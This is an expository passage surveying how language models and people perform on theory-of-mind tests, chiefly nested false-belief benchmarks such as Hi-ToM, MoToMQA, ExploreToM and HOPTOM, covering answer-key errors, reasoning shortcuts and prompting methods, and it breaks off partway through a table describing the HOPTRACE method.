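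Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best extraction score, 61.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best labelling score, 86.0%. Bawatneh and colleagues identify working out what each character knows as the bottleneck in both stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78% on the facts of the story but 53% on characters' beliefs about those facts. In the labelling stage, models got 56% to 75% of the knowledge-access labels right, compared with 50% for always choosing the most common label.

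Even the 75% score, from Mistral-Small, overstates how well the model tracks who knows what. It recognised 91% of private beliefs but only 10% of those shared by some of the characters. Shared beliefs make up about 6% of the total, so missing most of them had little effect on its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 78% of the shared beliefs but scored lower overall, at 67%.

These results may not only reflect difficulty reasoning about minds. Facts are easier to extract partly because they are already in the text, whereas a reader could reasonably list many different beliefs for each character. The reference answers came from a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored only 72.9% for extraction against human annotations of 21 stories. Using Llama 3.3 instead of GPT-5 for matching raised scores by 14 to 19 points but barely changed the ranking. Models also have to learn the labelling rules. GPT-5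 scored 83% on the full benchmark without worked examples, and 92% on the 21 human-annotated stories with two examples.

Individual stories provide stronger evidence. Bawatneh and colleagues found models that answered every multiple-choice question about a story correctly but, when asked to write out the beliefs, said a character knew about an event that the character had missed. FANToM revealed the same kind of inconsistency. Gemma 3 27B showed the reverse pattern, ranking second of nine models in extraction but last on the multiple-choice questions.

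### DynToM: beliefs that change over time

People also learn things between one meeting and the next. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can track these changes. Its benchmark, DynToM, has 1,100 series of five linked scenes and 78,100 questions about beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions. In one series, Angela realises her friend Kevin is unhappy at work. By their next meeting, she believes the job is affecting his mental health more severely.

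Some questions are about a single scene, while others are about whether, how or why a mental state changed. GPT-4o, the best of the ten models, scored 80.9% on beliefs in a single scene but 44.5% on questions about how beliefs change and what those changes affect. People's scores fell only from 83.8% to 77.6%. Over all questions, people averaged 77.7%, GPT-4o 64.0% and the ten models together 33.0%. Asking for chain of thought lowered GPT-4o's score to 61.1%, because it tended to analyse each scene separately without comparing them.

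The length of the text causes part of the difficulty. In series of seven scenes, GPT-4o's accuracy on changes between the third and fourth scenes was only 26%. It rose to 47% when Xiao and colleagues cut everything after the fourth scene, none of which the model needed. The low score therefore partly reflects trouble finding the relevant passage. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so DynToM doesn't show how 2026 models would do.

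### Knowing about the gap and acting on it

Newer models have been tested on acting within someone's limited knowledge instead of answering questions about it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) has models speak as characters in games. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model's character doesn't understand Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. Each scene has a second version with a different hidden fact. Zhang counts how often replies mention the fact from their own version and subtracts how often they mention the fact from the other, so lucky guesses cancel out.

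Eleven open-weight models used information from speech that the character couldn't understand at rates 67 percentage points above guessing. When the character couldn't hear the speech, the rate was 72 points above guessing. Most of the models answered correctly when asked separately what the character could hear or understand. One reply acknowledged that the character couldn't understand a word but still used the information, adding "something about the parking lot, though".

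Five of six proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol stayed within one point of zero and Claude Opus 5.5 within about five points, and both used the information freely when the character was entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points in the language scenes, but only 3 when it reasoned more. Good behaviour could also depend on trivial details. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information.

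*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) reports a similar lapse in a game where two players try to settle on the same word. When the players had different information, most models succeeded in only 20% to 30% of trials, usually because a player chose a word from its own knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better. Most models also failed more than half the time when both players had the same information, so unequal knowledge was only part of the problem.

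A simple remedy for role-play is to give the model only what its character can observe, much like the SimToM method of shortening the story to one character's view. When Zhang did this, the forbidden facts stopped appearing. The game's software, rather than the model, then keeps track of who knows what.

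## Nested belief: what one character thinks another thinks

One FANToM question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about his family's tradition. To answer it, the reader has to work out what Nina heard and what Collin thinks she heard. A nested belief is a belief about another person's belief, and a belief's order is the number of characters in the chain. "Ann thinks the key is in the box" is first order, and "Ann thinks Ben thinks the key is in the box" is second order. A question about where the key really is has order zero.

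Some sources count the reader as the first link in the chain ("I think that Ann thinks that Ben thinks..."), which makes the order one higher. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) calls "I think you believe" second order, while *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) calls it first order.

### The ice-cream van

In 1985, Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer published a second-order story that researchers still use. The characters, named John and Mary in *Theory of Mind, Personal Epistemology, and Science Learning*, see an ice-cream van in the park. Each later learns that the van has moved to the church, but neither knows that the other has heard. The test question is where John thinks Mary will go to buy ice cream.

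The right answer is the park, because as far as John knows, Mary hasn't heard about the move. Both of them are right about where the van is, and the only false belief that matters is John's belief about what Mary believes. A child will say "the church" whether they simply report where the van is or correctly work out where Mary will go. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, which used the same story, put the second-order question only to children who had passed a memory question and a reality question.

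Children begin to pass first-order tests at about four and second-order tests one to three years later, according to Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*. To find out what goes wrong in between, they used a story in which each kind of mistake leads to a different answer. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat sees this through the window, but Ayla doesn't notice him. When both are away, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand. The child then has to say where Ayla thinks Murat will look:

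| Answer | What the child has worked out |
|---|---|
| TV stand | where the chocolate is (order zero) |
| toy box | where Murat thinks it is (first order) |
| drawer | where Ayla thinks Murat thinks it is (second order) |

Only 17% of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% were first order and 29% were order zero, so most of these children reasoned about a belief but stopped one step short. Arslan and colleagues think that children of this age already have the skills they need but lack experience of when to apply the first-order step twice. Earlier studies differed on how common order-zero answers were. In one, none of the seven-year-olds gave them, but in preliminary results from another, they made up 60% of all answers.

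### From children to adults

Perner and Wimmer's story tests beliefs only up to the second order. In 1998, Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall published a harder test for adults, now known as the Imposing Memory Task. It uses stories about social situations, with some questions about nested mental states and others that only require remembering facts.

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) adapts a later version for children and compares 11 models with children aged seven to ten. It is not the survey of the same name. In one of its stories, Sam has just moved to a new town and asks his classmate Helen where he can buy stamps. She sends him to the wrong place, and he wonders whether she is playing a prank or is confused herself. One true-or-false statement is that Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew where the shop was.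 This is third order, because the chain runs from Helen to Sam and back to Helen. The matching memory statement, which combines three facts, is that Sam was looking for a shop that sells stamps and told another classmate, Pete, that he had asked Helen.

The memory statements serve as control questions. Studies with this test have usually found that people do worse as the nesting gets deeper but still remember equally long combinations of facts. They have also usually found that most adults can follow chains up to the fourth order. The 36 nine- and ten-year-olds in the 2023 study scored lower on second-order statements than on first-order ones, and their scores stayed low at higher orders. Their memory scores stayed above 85% except at one level, where a single confusing question lowered the score.

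GPT-4 did better than these children on questions beyond the second order, which used stories that had never been published, while nearly all of the other ten models did worse. On second-order stories like the one about the van, GPT-4 beat a group of seven- and eight-year-olds on average but scored well below them on the one with an entirely new plot. That group averaged only 0.23 out of 1, probably because the children had to read the story on a screen, type their answers and explain them. There was only one story for each degree of change to the familiar plot, so the result is more useful as a warning about familiar plots than as a measure of second-order ability.

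### MoToMQA: models against 29,000 adults

Street and colleagues, who include Dunbar, built a larger test, MoToMQA, on the same principle. It has seven handwritten stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters, on subjects such as infidelity and competition at work. Each story comes with 20 statements to judge true or false. Ten are about mental states, with one true and one false statement at each of five orders. The other ten are factual and combine a matching number of simple facts.

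In April 2023, 29,259 adults in the UK each read one story and judged one statement, with about 200 people per statement. Some could still see the story while answering and others couldn't, but this made no significant difference. The researchers scored each model by the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false", without letting it reason first.

| Order | Order counting the reader | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | Adults |
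|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 3 | 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 4 | 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 5 | 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | | 89% | 84% | 90% |

Flan-PaLM is a Google model trained to follow instructions. PaLM, the same model without that training, scored 59%, and GPT-3.5 scored 52%, about the same as guessing. GPT-3.5 answered "true" 44% of the time when "true" came first in the question and 23% when "false" came first, so its answers depended partly on the order of the options, which had nothing to do with the story. The order did not significantly affect the answers of GPT-4 or Flan-PaLM.

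GPT-4's score of 93% at the highest order attracted attention because the adults scored 82%. In the abstract of the journal version, published in January 2026, the researchers still write that GPT-4 "exceeds adult performance" at this order, although they found no significant difference. They used only 14 statements at each order and presented each one in four ways to get 56 answers. GPT-4 got 52 right and the adults 46. The only significant difference between GPT-4 and the adults was at the fourth order, where the adults did better.

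The adult scores also measure how often the majority was right, not how well a typical adult does. Street and colleagues counted a statement as correct for the adults if more than half of those who judged it were right. If 60% of people were right about every statement, the adults would score 100%. GPT-4 therefore seems to have been right about as often as the majority of a large group of adults.

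Both GPT-4 and the adults did worse at the third order than at a higher one, which is odd. The paper suggests that people may switch to a different mental process for deeper nesting, and that GPT-4 may have picked up the human pattern from its training text. Each order had only 14 statements, so a simpler possibility is that some of the third-order ones are just hard, though a check reported in the paper found nothing unusual about them.

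The factual statements are a useful control. GPT-4 got 94% of them right and the adults 98%, so neither had much trouble following the stories, and both did somewhat worse on mental states. These results are for models queried in 2023 and January 2024. Any new run would also have to consider contamination, because the stories were left out of the 2024 preprint to keep them out of training text but are included in the journal version's supplementary material.

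### Hi-ToM: longer chains from a story generator

He, Wu and colleagues (2023) generated the stories in *HI-TOM* with a program, so that it could also work out the right answer at any order. Five characters enter a room with an object in a container. One after another, each may move the object before leaving. The program adds irrelevant sentences, and in half of the stories characters also make false claims, publicly or privately, about where the object is. Each story has one to three of these rounds, followed by five questions, one at each order from zero to four. Each question has 15 options, so guessing gives a score of about 7% (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, 2026).

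In a one-round example, a pear starts in a red chest. Emma moves it to a blue suitcase and leaves. Two others leave without touching it. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves, and finally Isabella puts it back in the red chest. Aiden then announces that it is in a blue drawer. By the rules in the prompt, characters believe someone who left the room after they did, and liars don't believe their own lies. The answers therefore come apart:

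- The pear is really in the red chest.
- Aiden thinks it is in the blue crate.
- Aiden thinks Emma thinks it is in the blue drawer, because she left before him and will trust his announcement.

GPT-4 answered 58% of all questions correctly with direct prompting and 60% with chain of thought. He et al. also measured cumulative joint accuracy, which credits an answer only if the model also got every lower-order question about the story right. By this measure, scores fell from nearly perfect at order zero to nearly zero at order four. Some of that fall comes from the measure itself, since each higher order adds another question that the model has to get right, but ordinary accuracy also dropped sharply.

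The errors resemble those of the five-year-olds. GPT-4's second-order answer was the same as its first-order answer 72% of the time, although the two should have matched in only 31% of cases. When asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is, it chose the green box, "as that's where Jack last saw it". When the correct answers were the same, GPT-4 could get credit for the second-order question by in effect answering only the first-order one.

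Newer models do much better. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, tested four of them on 80 questions at each order, with chain of thought:

| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 89% | 60% | 69% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 93% | 85% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 95% | 89% | 84% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 94% | 65% | 63% | 59% |

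The decline is moderate compared with the collapse in 2023. GPT-5.4 scored lowest at the second order, but with 80 questions per order, the difference between 60% and 71% could be chance. It also used about 600 tokens per question, compared with Gemini's 1,100, so it may have reasoned less before answering.

### ExploreToM: searching for stories that a model fails

Most stories that a program assembles at random don't require a model to track who believes what. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 stories with the simplest actions (entering, leaving and moving an object). In at least 78% of them, no question's answer depended on whose beliefs the question was about. Their system, ExploreToM, instead searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong.

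A language model first proposes a setting with characters, objects and places. A program then builds the plot from a fixed list of actions, each with hand-written rules for who learns what. The list includes secret watching and distraction, so one character can see another salt an apple without the other knowing. After every few actions, the program puts questions to the target model and gives the unfinished story s a score:

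f(s) = g(s) + h(s).

Here g(s) is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The second term, h(s), penalises stories that are unlikely to end up with the required number of characters and events. It is 0.1 times the share of sampled continuations that miss those requirements. If the model answers 40% of the questions correctly and 20 of 50 continuations miss the requirements, the score is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44. The search continues from the stories with the lowest scores, so it favours those about which the model answers more questions wrongly.

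The paper's abstract reports accuracies "as low as 0% and 9%" for Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. These are the worst results from 18 sets of allowed actions, on first-order questions, in stories chosen because the model failed them. Across first- and second-order questions from all the sets, Llama scored 57% and GPT-4o scored 61%, each on stories built to make it fail. The low figures show that a search can find serious failures, but not how often a model would fail on an ordinary story. The answer key is reliable, since it matched 99 of 100 answers in a human check.

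It is less clear that the failures come from difficulty reasoning about other minds. GPT-4o scored 58% on questions where the answer depended on which character's belief was being asked about, but only 37% on questions that every character would answer the same way. The second kind only requires keeping track of events, so much of the difficulty lies in doing that.

Sclar and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on 79,700 ExploreToM questions. Its Hi-ToM score rose from 30% to 59%, but its score on FANToM's long conversations stayed near zero. The researchers attribute the low FANToM score to length, since the training stories were much shorter. Whatever the reason, a model can improve a lot on generated stories by training on similar ones and still fail at the same kind of question about a conversation.

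### Three ways to help a model

Other researchers leave the model as it is and organise its reasoning for it. The ice-cream story shows how their methods differ. It has three events:

1. John and Mary see the van in the park.
2. Someone tells John that the van is at the church.
3. Someone tells Mary the same thing.

SimToM, described earlier, has the model answer from a version of the story that contains only what one character witnessed. John's version contains events 1 and 2, so it leaves out the most misleading fact, that Mary has heard the news. One round of filtering turns a second-order question into a first-order one, so the model still has to infer that Mary missed event 2.

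Another approach keeps a record of beliefs for each character. SymbolicToM, published by Melanie Sclar and others in 2023, draws a graph of what each character believes, and further graphs of what each thinks the others believe. To answer a question, the program looks up the graph for the chain of characters in the question. The number of graphs grows quickly with each level of nesting. With five characters, there are 20 possible second-order chains and 320 fourth-order ones, even if no character can appear twice in a row.

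TimeToM avoids this by numbering the events and recording a timeline of beliefs for each character. According to Lei and colleagues, it answers a nested question using only the times that all the characters in the chain have access to. John has access to times 1 and 2, and Mary to times 1 and 3. They share only time 1, when the van was in the park, so the method gives the right answer. Shared times are not enough, though, when someone watches in secret. Ayla and Murat both saw the chocolate go into the toy box, so the overlap would suggest that Ayla expects Murat to look there. She doesn't, because she doesn't know that he saw.

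RecToM, Lei and colleagues' method, applies the filter repeatedly. The model turns the story into a list of events, with a record of the facts after each one. It then builds John's version, leaving out what he didn't witness and assuming he still believes what he last knew. Next it builds Mary's version from John's version, not from the full story. In John's version nobody has told Mary anything, so for her the van is still in the park. The original question is now "Where is the van?", which the model answers from this last version. The same procedure handles Ayla's mistake, because Murat's look through the window is already missing from her version.

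The overall Hi-ToM scores were:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 77.8% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| SimToM | 89.8% | 91.3% | 90.8% | 83.8% |
| TimeToM | 90.3% | 87.8% | 85.3% | 70.3% |
| RecToM | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 99.5% |

SimToM and TimeToM helped GPT-5.4 a good deal, but TimeToM made the other three models perform worse. RecToM brought all four close to perfect, but GPT-5.4 used about 11 times as many tokens with it as with chain of thought.

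Lei and colleagues then removed parts of RecToM to see which ones mattered. Ordinary code normally updates the record of facts, but GPT-5.4 still scored 100% when it made the updates itself. Without the record, it scored 93%, well above its result with chain of thought. GPT-5.4 could therefore carry out each step when given a procedure that specified the order, but it often failed to put the steps together by itself. Arslan and colleagues suspect that five-year-olds have a similar difficulty.

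As with SimToM, the researchers supplied part of the reasoning. For Hi-ToM, this included rules about who can observe what, such as the rule that characters see what happens in a room while they are in it. FANToM uses conversations, which are less structured than Hi-ToM's stories. On its first- and second-order questions, RecToM raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 88.0% to 97.5% and Gemini's from 83.0% to 91.4%. Some of the remaining errors came from treating a character who heard only the end of a conversation as having heard all of it.

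## When a nested question needs nested reasoning

A question can name four characters and still need only one step of reasoning. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch a cake go into the fridge. Anyone who knows where the cake is can say where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is, because the answer is the fridge for all of them. GPT-4 earned part of its score on Hi-ToM in a similar way, by repeating its first-order answer to a second-order question. Tests for adults have the same weakness, and adults score far lower when psychologists remove it.

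### Shortcuts in tests for adults

Studies that grew out of the Imposing Memory Task reported that most adults can follow four or five levels of nesting. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, asked what answer a reader would reach by following only part of the chain. The reader might start with the first character and stop early, or start with the last and work backward. They listed the 16 partial chains in a nine-level true-or-false question from an earlier study, about three housemates and a shopping list. Fourteen lead to "false", the right answer to the full question, so a reader could answer correctly without following all nine levels. More than half of the questions in two earlier studies had similar problems.

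Wilson and colleagues then wrote stories in which most partial chains lead to a wrong answer. In one, Peter leaves his drawing in a box in the garden and goes indoors. His sister Mary hides it behind a bush while Mum, Dad and Gran watch. The adults see the wind blow it under the car, but Mary doesn't. Mum then goes inside. Dad tells Mary to leave the drawing in the kitchen, and Gran later suggests Mum's study. Instead, Mary meets Peter and they put it on a shelf in the living room. Once Mary has gone, Peter hides it in his bedroom. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is.

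| Characters the reader takes into account | Answer |
|---|---|
| Peter | bedroom |
| Peter, Mary | living room |
| Gran | study |
| Dad, Gran | kitchen |
| Mum, Dad, Gran | under the car |
| Mary, Mum, Dad, Gran | behind the bush |
| all five | little box |

Peter was indoors when the picture went behind the bush and under the car. As far as he knows, the adults last saw it in the box.

In the first study, 66 adults answered a fifth-order question about each of four stories, choosing from seven options, so guessing would be right 14% of the time. They were right 80% of the time on two older stories and 17% on the two new ones. People in a second study who saw only the new stories scored 15%. Another group scored 45% when they were offered a £10 bonus for a perfect result, encouraged to use pen and paper, and given easier questions that built up to the fifth-order one. Everyone could reread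 the story while answering.

The new stories may be harder for other reasons too, since they have five characters instead of four and one of them is much longer. But they still allow some shortcuts. In the garden story, a reader who starts with Peter and stops at Mum or Dad also arrives at the little box. Researchers still disagree about whether human social sophistication depends on increasingly deep nesting. Robin Dunbar claims that it does, but Apperly (2025), in *What makes social abilities sophisticated?*, argues that the evidence is weak. Apperly co-wrote the 2023 study, and Dunbar helped to create MoToMQA.

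### Counting the events behind a question

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's effective order, a measure of how much of the question's nesting the story actually uses. To calculate it, one finds the latest event that settles the belief for each opening part of the chain, then counts the distinct events.

Take a story about a key:

1. Ann, Ben and Carl see someone put the key in a drawer.
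2. Carl leaves. Ann and Ben see someone move the key to a box.
3. Ben leaves. Ann moves the key to a bag.

Where does Ann think Ben thinks Carl thinks the key is?

| Opening part of the chain | Latest event that settles it | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Ann thinks | 3 | bag |
| Ann thinks Ben thinks | 2 | box |
| Ann thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks | 1 | drawer |

The question draws on three different events, so its effective order is three. In general, for a chain of *k* characters, let *s*ⱼ be the number of the latest event that settles the belief formed by the first *j* characters. The effective order *r* is then

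r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}| ≤ k,

where the vertical bars mean the number of different members in the set. Here r = |{3, 2, 1}| = 3. A question has full effective order when r = k.

Now suppose all three stay in the room and see every move. The third event determines every part of the chain, so r = |{3, 3, 3}| = 1. The question is worded the same, but its answer is now the bag, where the key really is.

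A question with full effective order can still allow a shortcut. In the original version, Carl himself believes the key is in the drawer, so a reader can ignore Ann and Ben and still answer correctly. The story can remove this shortcut by having Carl watch through the window, without Ann noticing, as she moves the key to the bag. Carl now believes the key is in the bag, but Ann doesn't know that, so the right answer is still the drawer.

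You and colleagues call a question shortcut-resistant if its answer differs from the truth, from the answer to every shorter opening part of the question, and from what the first and last characters believe. The revised question about the key meets this definition. But a reader who leaves out Ann and works out only where Ben thinks Carl thinks the key is will also answer "the drawer", as will a reader who leaves out Ben. The question can therefore be answered in two steps instead of three.

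Wilson and colleagues' garden story blocks shortcuts of this kind, because every chain that works backward from Gran and stops before Peter gives a wrong answer. But its effective order is only three, because Peter putting the drawing in the little box settles the last three opening parts of the chain. A careful test would need to check both that shortcuts fail and how high the effective order is.

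The classic stories for children do well by these standards. The questions about the ice-cream van and Murat's chocolate both have an effective order of two, the maximum for a second-order question. In each, the right answer also differs from where the object really is and from where either character thinks it is.

### What the audit found

You et al. calculated the effective order of the hardest questions in three benchmarks from the logs of the programs that generated the stories. ToMi, the 2019 benchmark, uses Sally-Anne-style stories.

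| Benchmark | Order of the questions | Number audited | Mean effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions draw on four different events, and 89 draw on one or two. Adding characters to the chain raises the mean effective order only from 1.40 for second-order questions to 2.07 for fourth-order ones.

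Most of the lost steps in Hi-ToM (54%) occur when the character added to the chain saw the deciding event together with the characters before them. Another 33% occur when characters leave at different times but nobody moves the object in between. For example, if Carl leaves and then Ben leaves before anyone moves the key, both last saw it in the same place. The remaining 13% come from an announcement that settles several beliefs at once. In ToMi and ExploreToM, the most common reason is that characters leave at different times with no move in between.

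He et al. tried to prevent shortcuts in Hi-ToM. They spread the right answers fairly evenly through the stories, so that a model couldn't succeed by always naming the object's first or last location. They also added false claims, which help a little. Of the fourth-order questions with claims, 6.7% have full effective order, compared with none of those without. But 85% of fourth-order answers match either the object's real location or the answer to a shorter opening part of the same chain, so a model that stops early will often be right.

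The high Hi-ToM scores of recent models are therefore weak evidence of fourth-order reasoning. But a question with a low effective order can still be hard. GPT-4o struggled with ExploreToM, even though the second-order location questions in the audited sample draw on barely more than one event each. The reader still has to find that event among the others. The earlier paper *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (2024) proposes measuring difficulty by how many states a reader has to track. By this measure, a story in which the key moves ten times in front of everyone would be harder than one in which it moves once, though both would have an effective order of one.

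People wrote MoToMQA's stories by hand and there are no logs, so You et al. had a language model identify the event behind each belief instead. They also found that MoToMQA's levels are based on the total number of mental-state verbs, including verbs joined side by side rather than nested. Its top-level statements, which are fifth order if the reader isn't counted, are therefore nested only three or four deep. Their mean effective order is 2.00, and no statement in the test has an effective order above three.

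Of the 21 true statements with chains of at least three characters, ten require almost no inference because the story states the nested mental state outright. GPT-4's high score on the top-level statements is therefore poor evidence that it can reason at the fifth order, and the same is true of the adults' score. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the annotating model's judgement and because MoToMQA also asks about desires, intentions and emotions.

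### Errors in the answer keys

The audit also compared the benchmarks' official answers with those of a program that applies the rules above. For ToMi, the two agreed on all 550 second-order questions that the benchmark labels as requiring theory of mind, but disagreed on about 460 (32%) of the other 1,448.

These disagreements fit a known fault in ToMi. *Textual Time Travel* (Arodi and Cheung, 2021) found that some of its second-order answers were wrong. In one story, Liam, Chloe and Hunter are in a bedroom with a pineapple in a green cupboard. Liam leaves, and then Hunter moves the pineapple to a blue pantry. Liam missed the move, so he should think that Hunter will look in the green cupboard, but the official answer is the blue pantry. The program that wrote the stories had failed to keep its record of beliefs up to date when a character left before the move and when a character who had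 left went into a different room.

The error is worse than random noise because models earn the point by ignoring Liam's beliefs and naming the pineapple's real location, and lose it by following his beliefs. Arodi and Cheung corrected the program and regenerated the stories, but the release that You et al. audited still shows the pattern.

Other ToMi answers depend on details that the story leaves out. In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, which introduced SymbolicToM, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested one such story on 20 people. In the story, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object from a basket to another container. When the object was a hat and the container a box, 80% gave the official answer, that Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. Only 20% gave that answer when the object was an apple and the container a pantry.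 People expect a pantry to be in or near the kitchen, where Ethan could see the apple. The researchers addressed this by adding a sentence to specify which room each container is in.

Each of Hi-ToM's 600 questions appears twice, once for direct prompting and once for chain of thought. The official answers in the two copies differ for 138 questions, including 55 of the 120 at the fourth order. Someone who gave the same answer to both copies of every question could score at most 88.5% overall and 77% at the fourth order, however well they reasoned.

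### HOPTOM: deciding who knows what before writing the story

You et al. built their own benchmark, HOPTOM, by first deciding who would learn what and which questions to ask, then writing a story to match, which reverses the usual process. This let them check that every main question had full effective order, up to the fifth.

The ten plots involve things like secret watching, lies, honest mistakes, late news and people who are in the room but not paying attention. Each plot has ten variants with different names, settings and objects, and each variant is written as both a prose story and a dialogue, for a total of 200 texts. Every text has five main questions, one at each order, and four control questions. The controls are worded similarly, but either several parts of the chain depend on one event or the right answer is the same as for a simpler question. Models answer in their own words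 instead of choosing from a list.

Under direct prompting, four recent models scored as follows on the main questions:

| Model | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
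| Mean | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

The fall from 73.5% to 20.0% is large, but small differences between neighbouring orders mean little. The 200 questions at each order come from only ten plots, so one awkward plot can change a score by up to ten points. The slight rise at the fifth order for two of the models may also come from the design. In the main questions, each character added to the chain leads back to an earlier event, so the fifth-order answer is always a place from early in the story. A model can therefore sometimes be right just by naming an early location.

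The models also got these scores without extended reasoning, which is not how people would normally use them on a hard problem. With chain of thought, the mean over all five orders rose from 39.7% to 55.2% on the 500 main questions about the prose stories. Most of the gain came from Claude and Gemini, which improved by about 25 points each, while GPT-6 Sol improved by less than three. At the fourth order, the mean with chain of thought was 39.3%. When You and colleagues turned on the models' built-in reasoning, the mean reached 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth.

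The form of the answer can matter even more. When the researchers offered seven options for the same questions, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 35.2% to 89.2%, GPT-6 Sol stayed at about 55% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped slightly. You et al. note that options can give cues and let a model rule out wrong answers, but that doesn't explain why Claude gained 54 points and GPT-6 Sol almost none. Whatever the reason, Claude's low scores with open answers are not a reliable estimate of what it can work out.

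People found the questions hard too. Twenty adults from an online panel in China each read three of the stories and answered all 27 questions about them. From first to fifth order, they scored 58%, 32%, 58%, 7% and 12% on the main questions. They scored 42% on the fourth-order controls, which suggests that simpler routes to the answer helped them a good deal. But they couldn't reread a story once the questions began, so they could answer wrongly just by forgetting where the passport was. The models had the full text in the prompt. The 45% scored by Wilson and colleagues' participants, who had the text in front of them, a bonus and some guidance, is probably closer to what people can do when they try hard.

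*CogBattery* (2026), which gave 13 psychological tasks to 54 models, found that the models' accuracy fell less steeply than people's as nesting deepened. But accuracy was higher on the mental-state questions at some levels of nesting and higher on the matched control questions at others, so the gentler decline isn't evidence that the models reason better about nested beliefs.

### Why models stop early

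If models answer nested questions by following only part of the chain of beliefs, their wrong answers should match the answers to shorter questions. You et al. tested this with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, under direct prompting. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's matched the right answer to a question that kept only the opening part of the chain. In the key story, such an error would be "the box", where Ann thinks Ben thinks the key is. On second-order questions, most errors gave the last character's own belief.

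The results on shortcut-resistant questions are similar. On second-order and higher main questions, Gemma scored 64% and Qwen 56% when a shortcut gave the right answer, but both scored only 10% when it did not.

A matching answer could still be a coincidence, so the researchers tested which part of the story each answer depended on. Language models draw information from earlier text through a mechanism called attention. The researchers blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph at a time, which in effect hid that paragraph, and measured how much less probable the model's original answer became.

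When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the event that settles the full chain lowered the log-probability of its answer by 16.7 nats for Gemma and 12.1 for Qwen. A drop of 12 nats makes an answer about 160,000 times less probable. Hiding a paragraph that settles only a shorter part of the chain lowered the log-probability by 0.5 nats or less on average.

The pattern reversed for errors that matched the answer to a shorter question (214 for Gemma and 187 for Qwen). Hiding the paragraph that settles the shorter question had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen's, while hiding the paragraph that settles the full question made almost no difference. So when one of these models wrongly answers "the box", it is usually relying on the sentence about the box, which is evidence for a different belief from the one in the question.

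The models' correct answers depended heavily on one paragraph and very little on the paragraphs for the intermediate steps. This could mean that the models find the deciding event without first working out what Ann thinks, then what Ann thinks Ben thinks, and so on. You and colleagues accept that effective order describes the story and the question, and doesn't establish the minimum computation a reader needs. Their tests also don't rule out that the models represent the intermediate beliefs in some other way.

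### HOPTRACE: a model keeps the records and a program does the nesting

HOPTRACE, the method that You and colleagues propose, gives the choice of evidence to an ordinary program. A language model reads the story once and turns it into a list of records. Each record states where the object is, who saw or heard this, who knows that they did, and whose own belief changed. For the version of the key story in which Carl watches through the window, the list is:

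| Record | Place | Who has access | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drawer | Ann, Ben and Carl together | {Ann, Ben, Carl} |
| 2 | box | Ann and Ben together | {Ann, Ben} |
| 3 | bag | Ann, with Carl watching her in secret | {Carl} → {Ann} |

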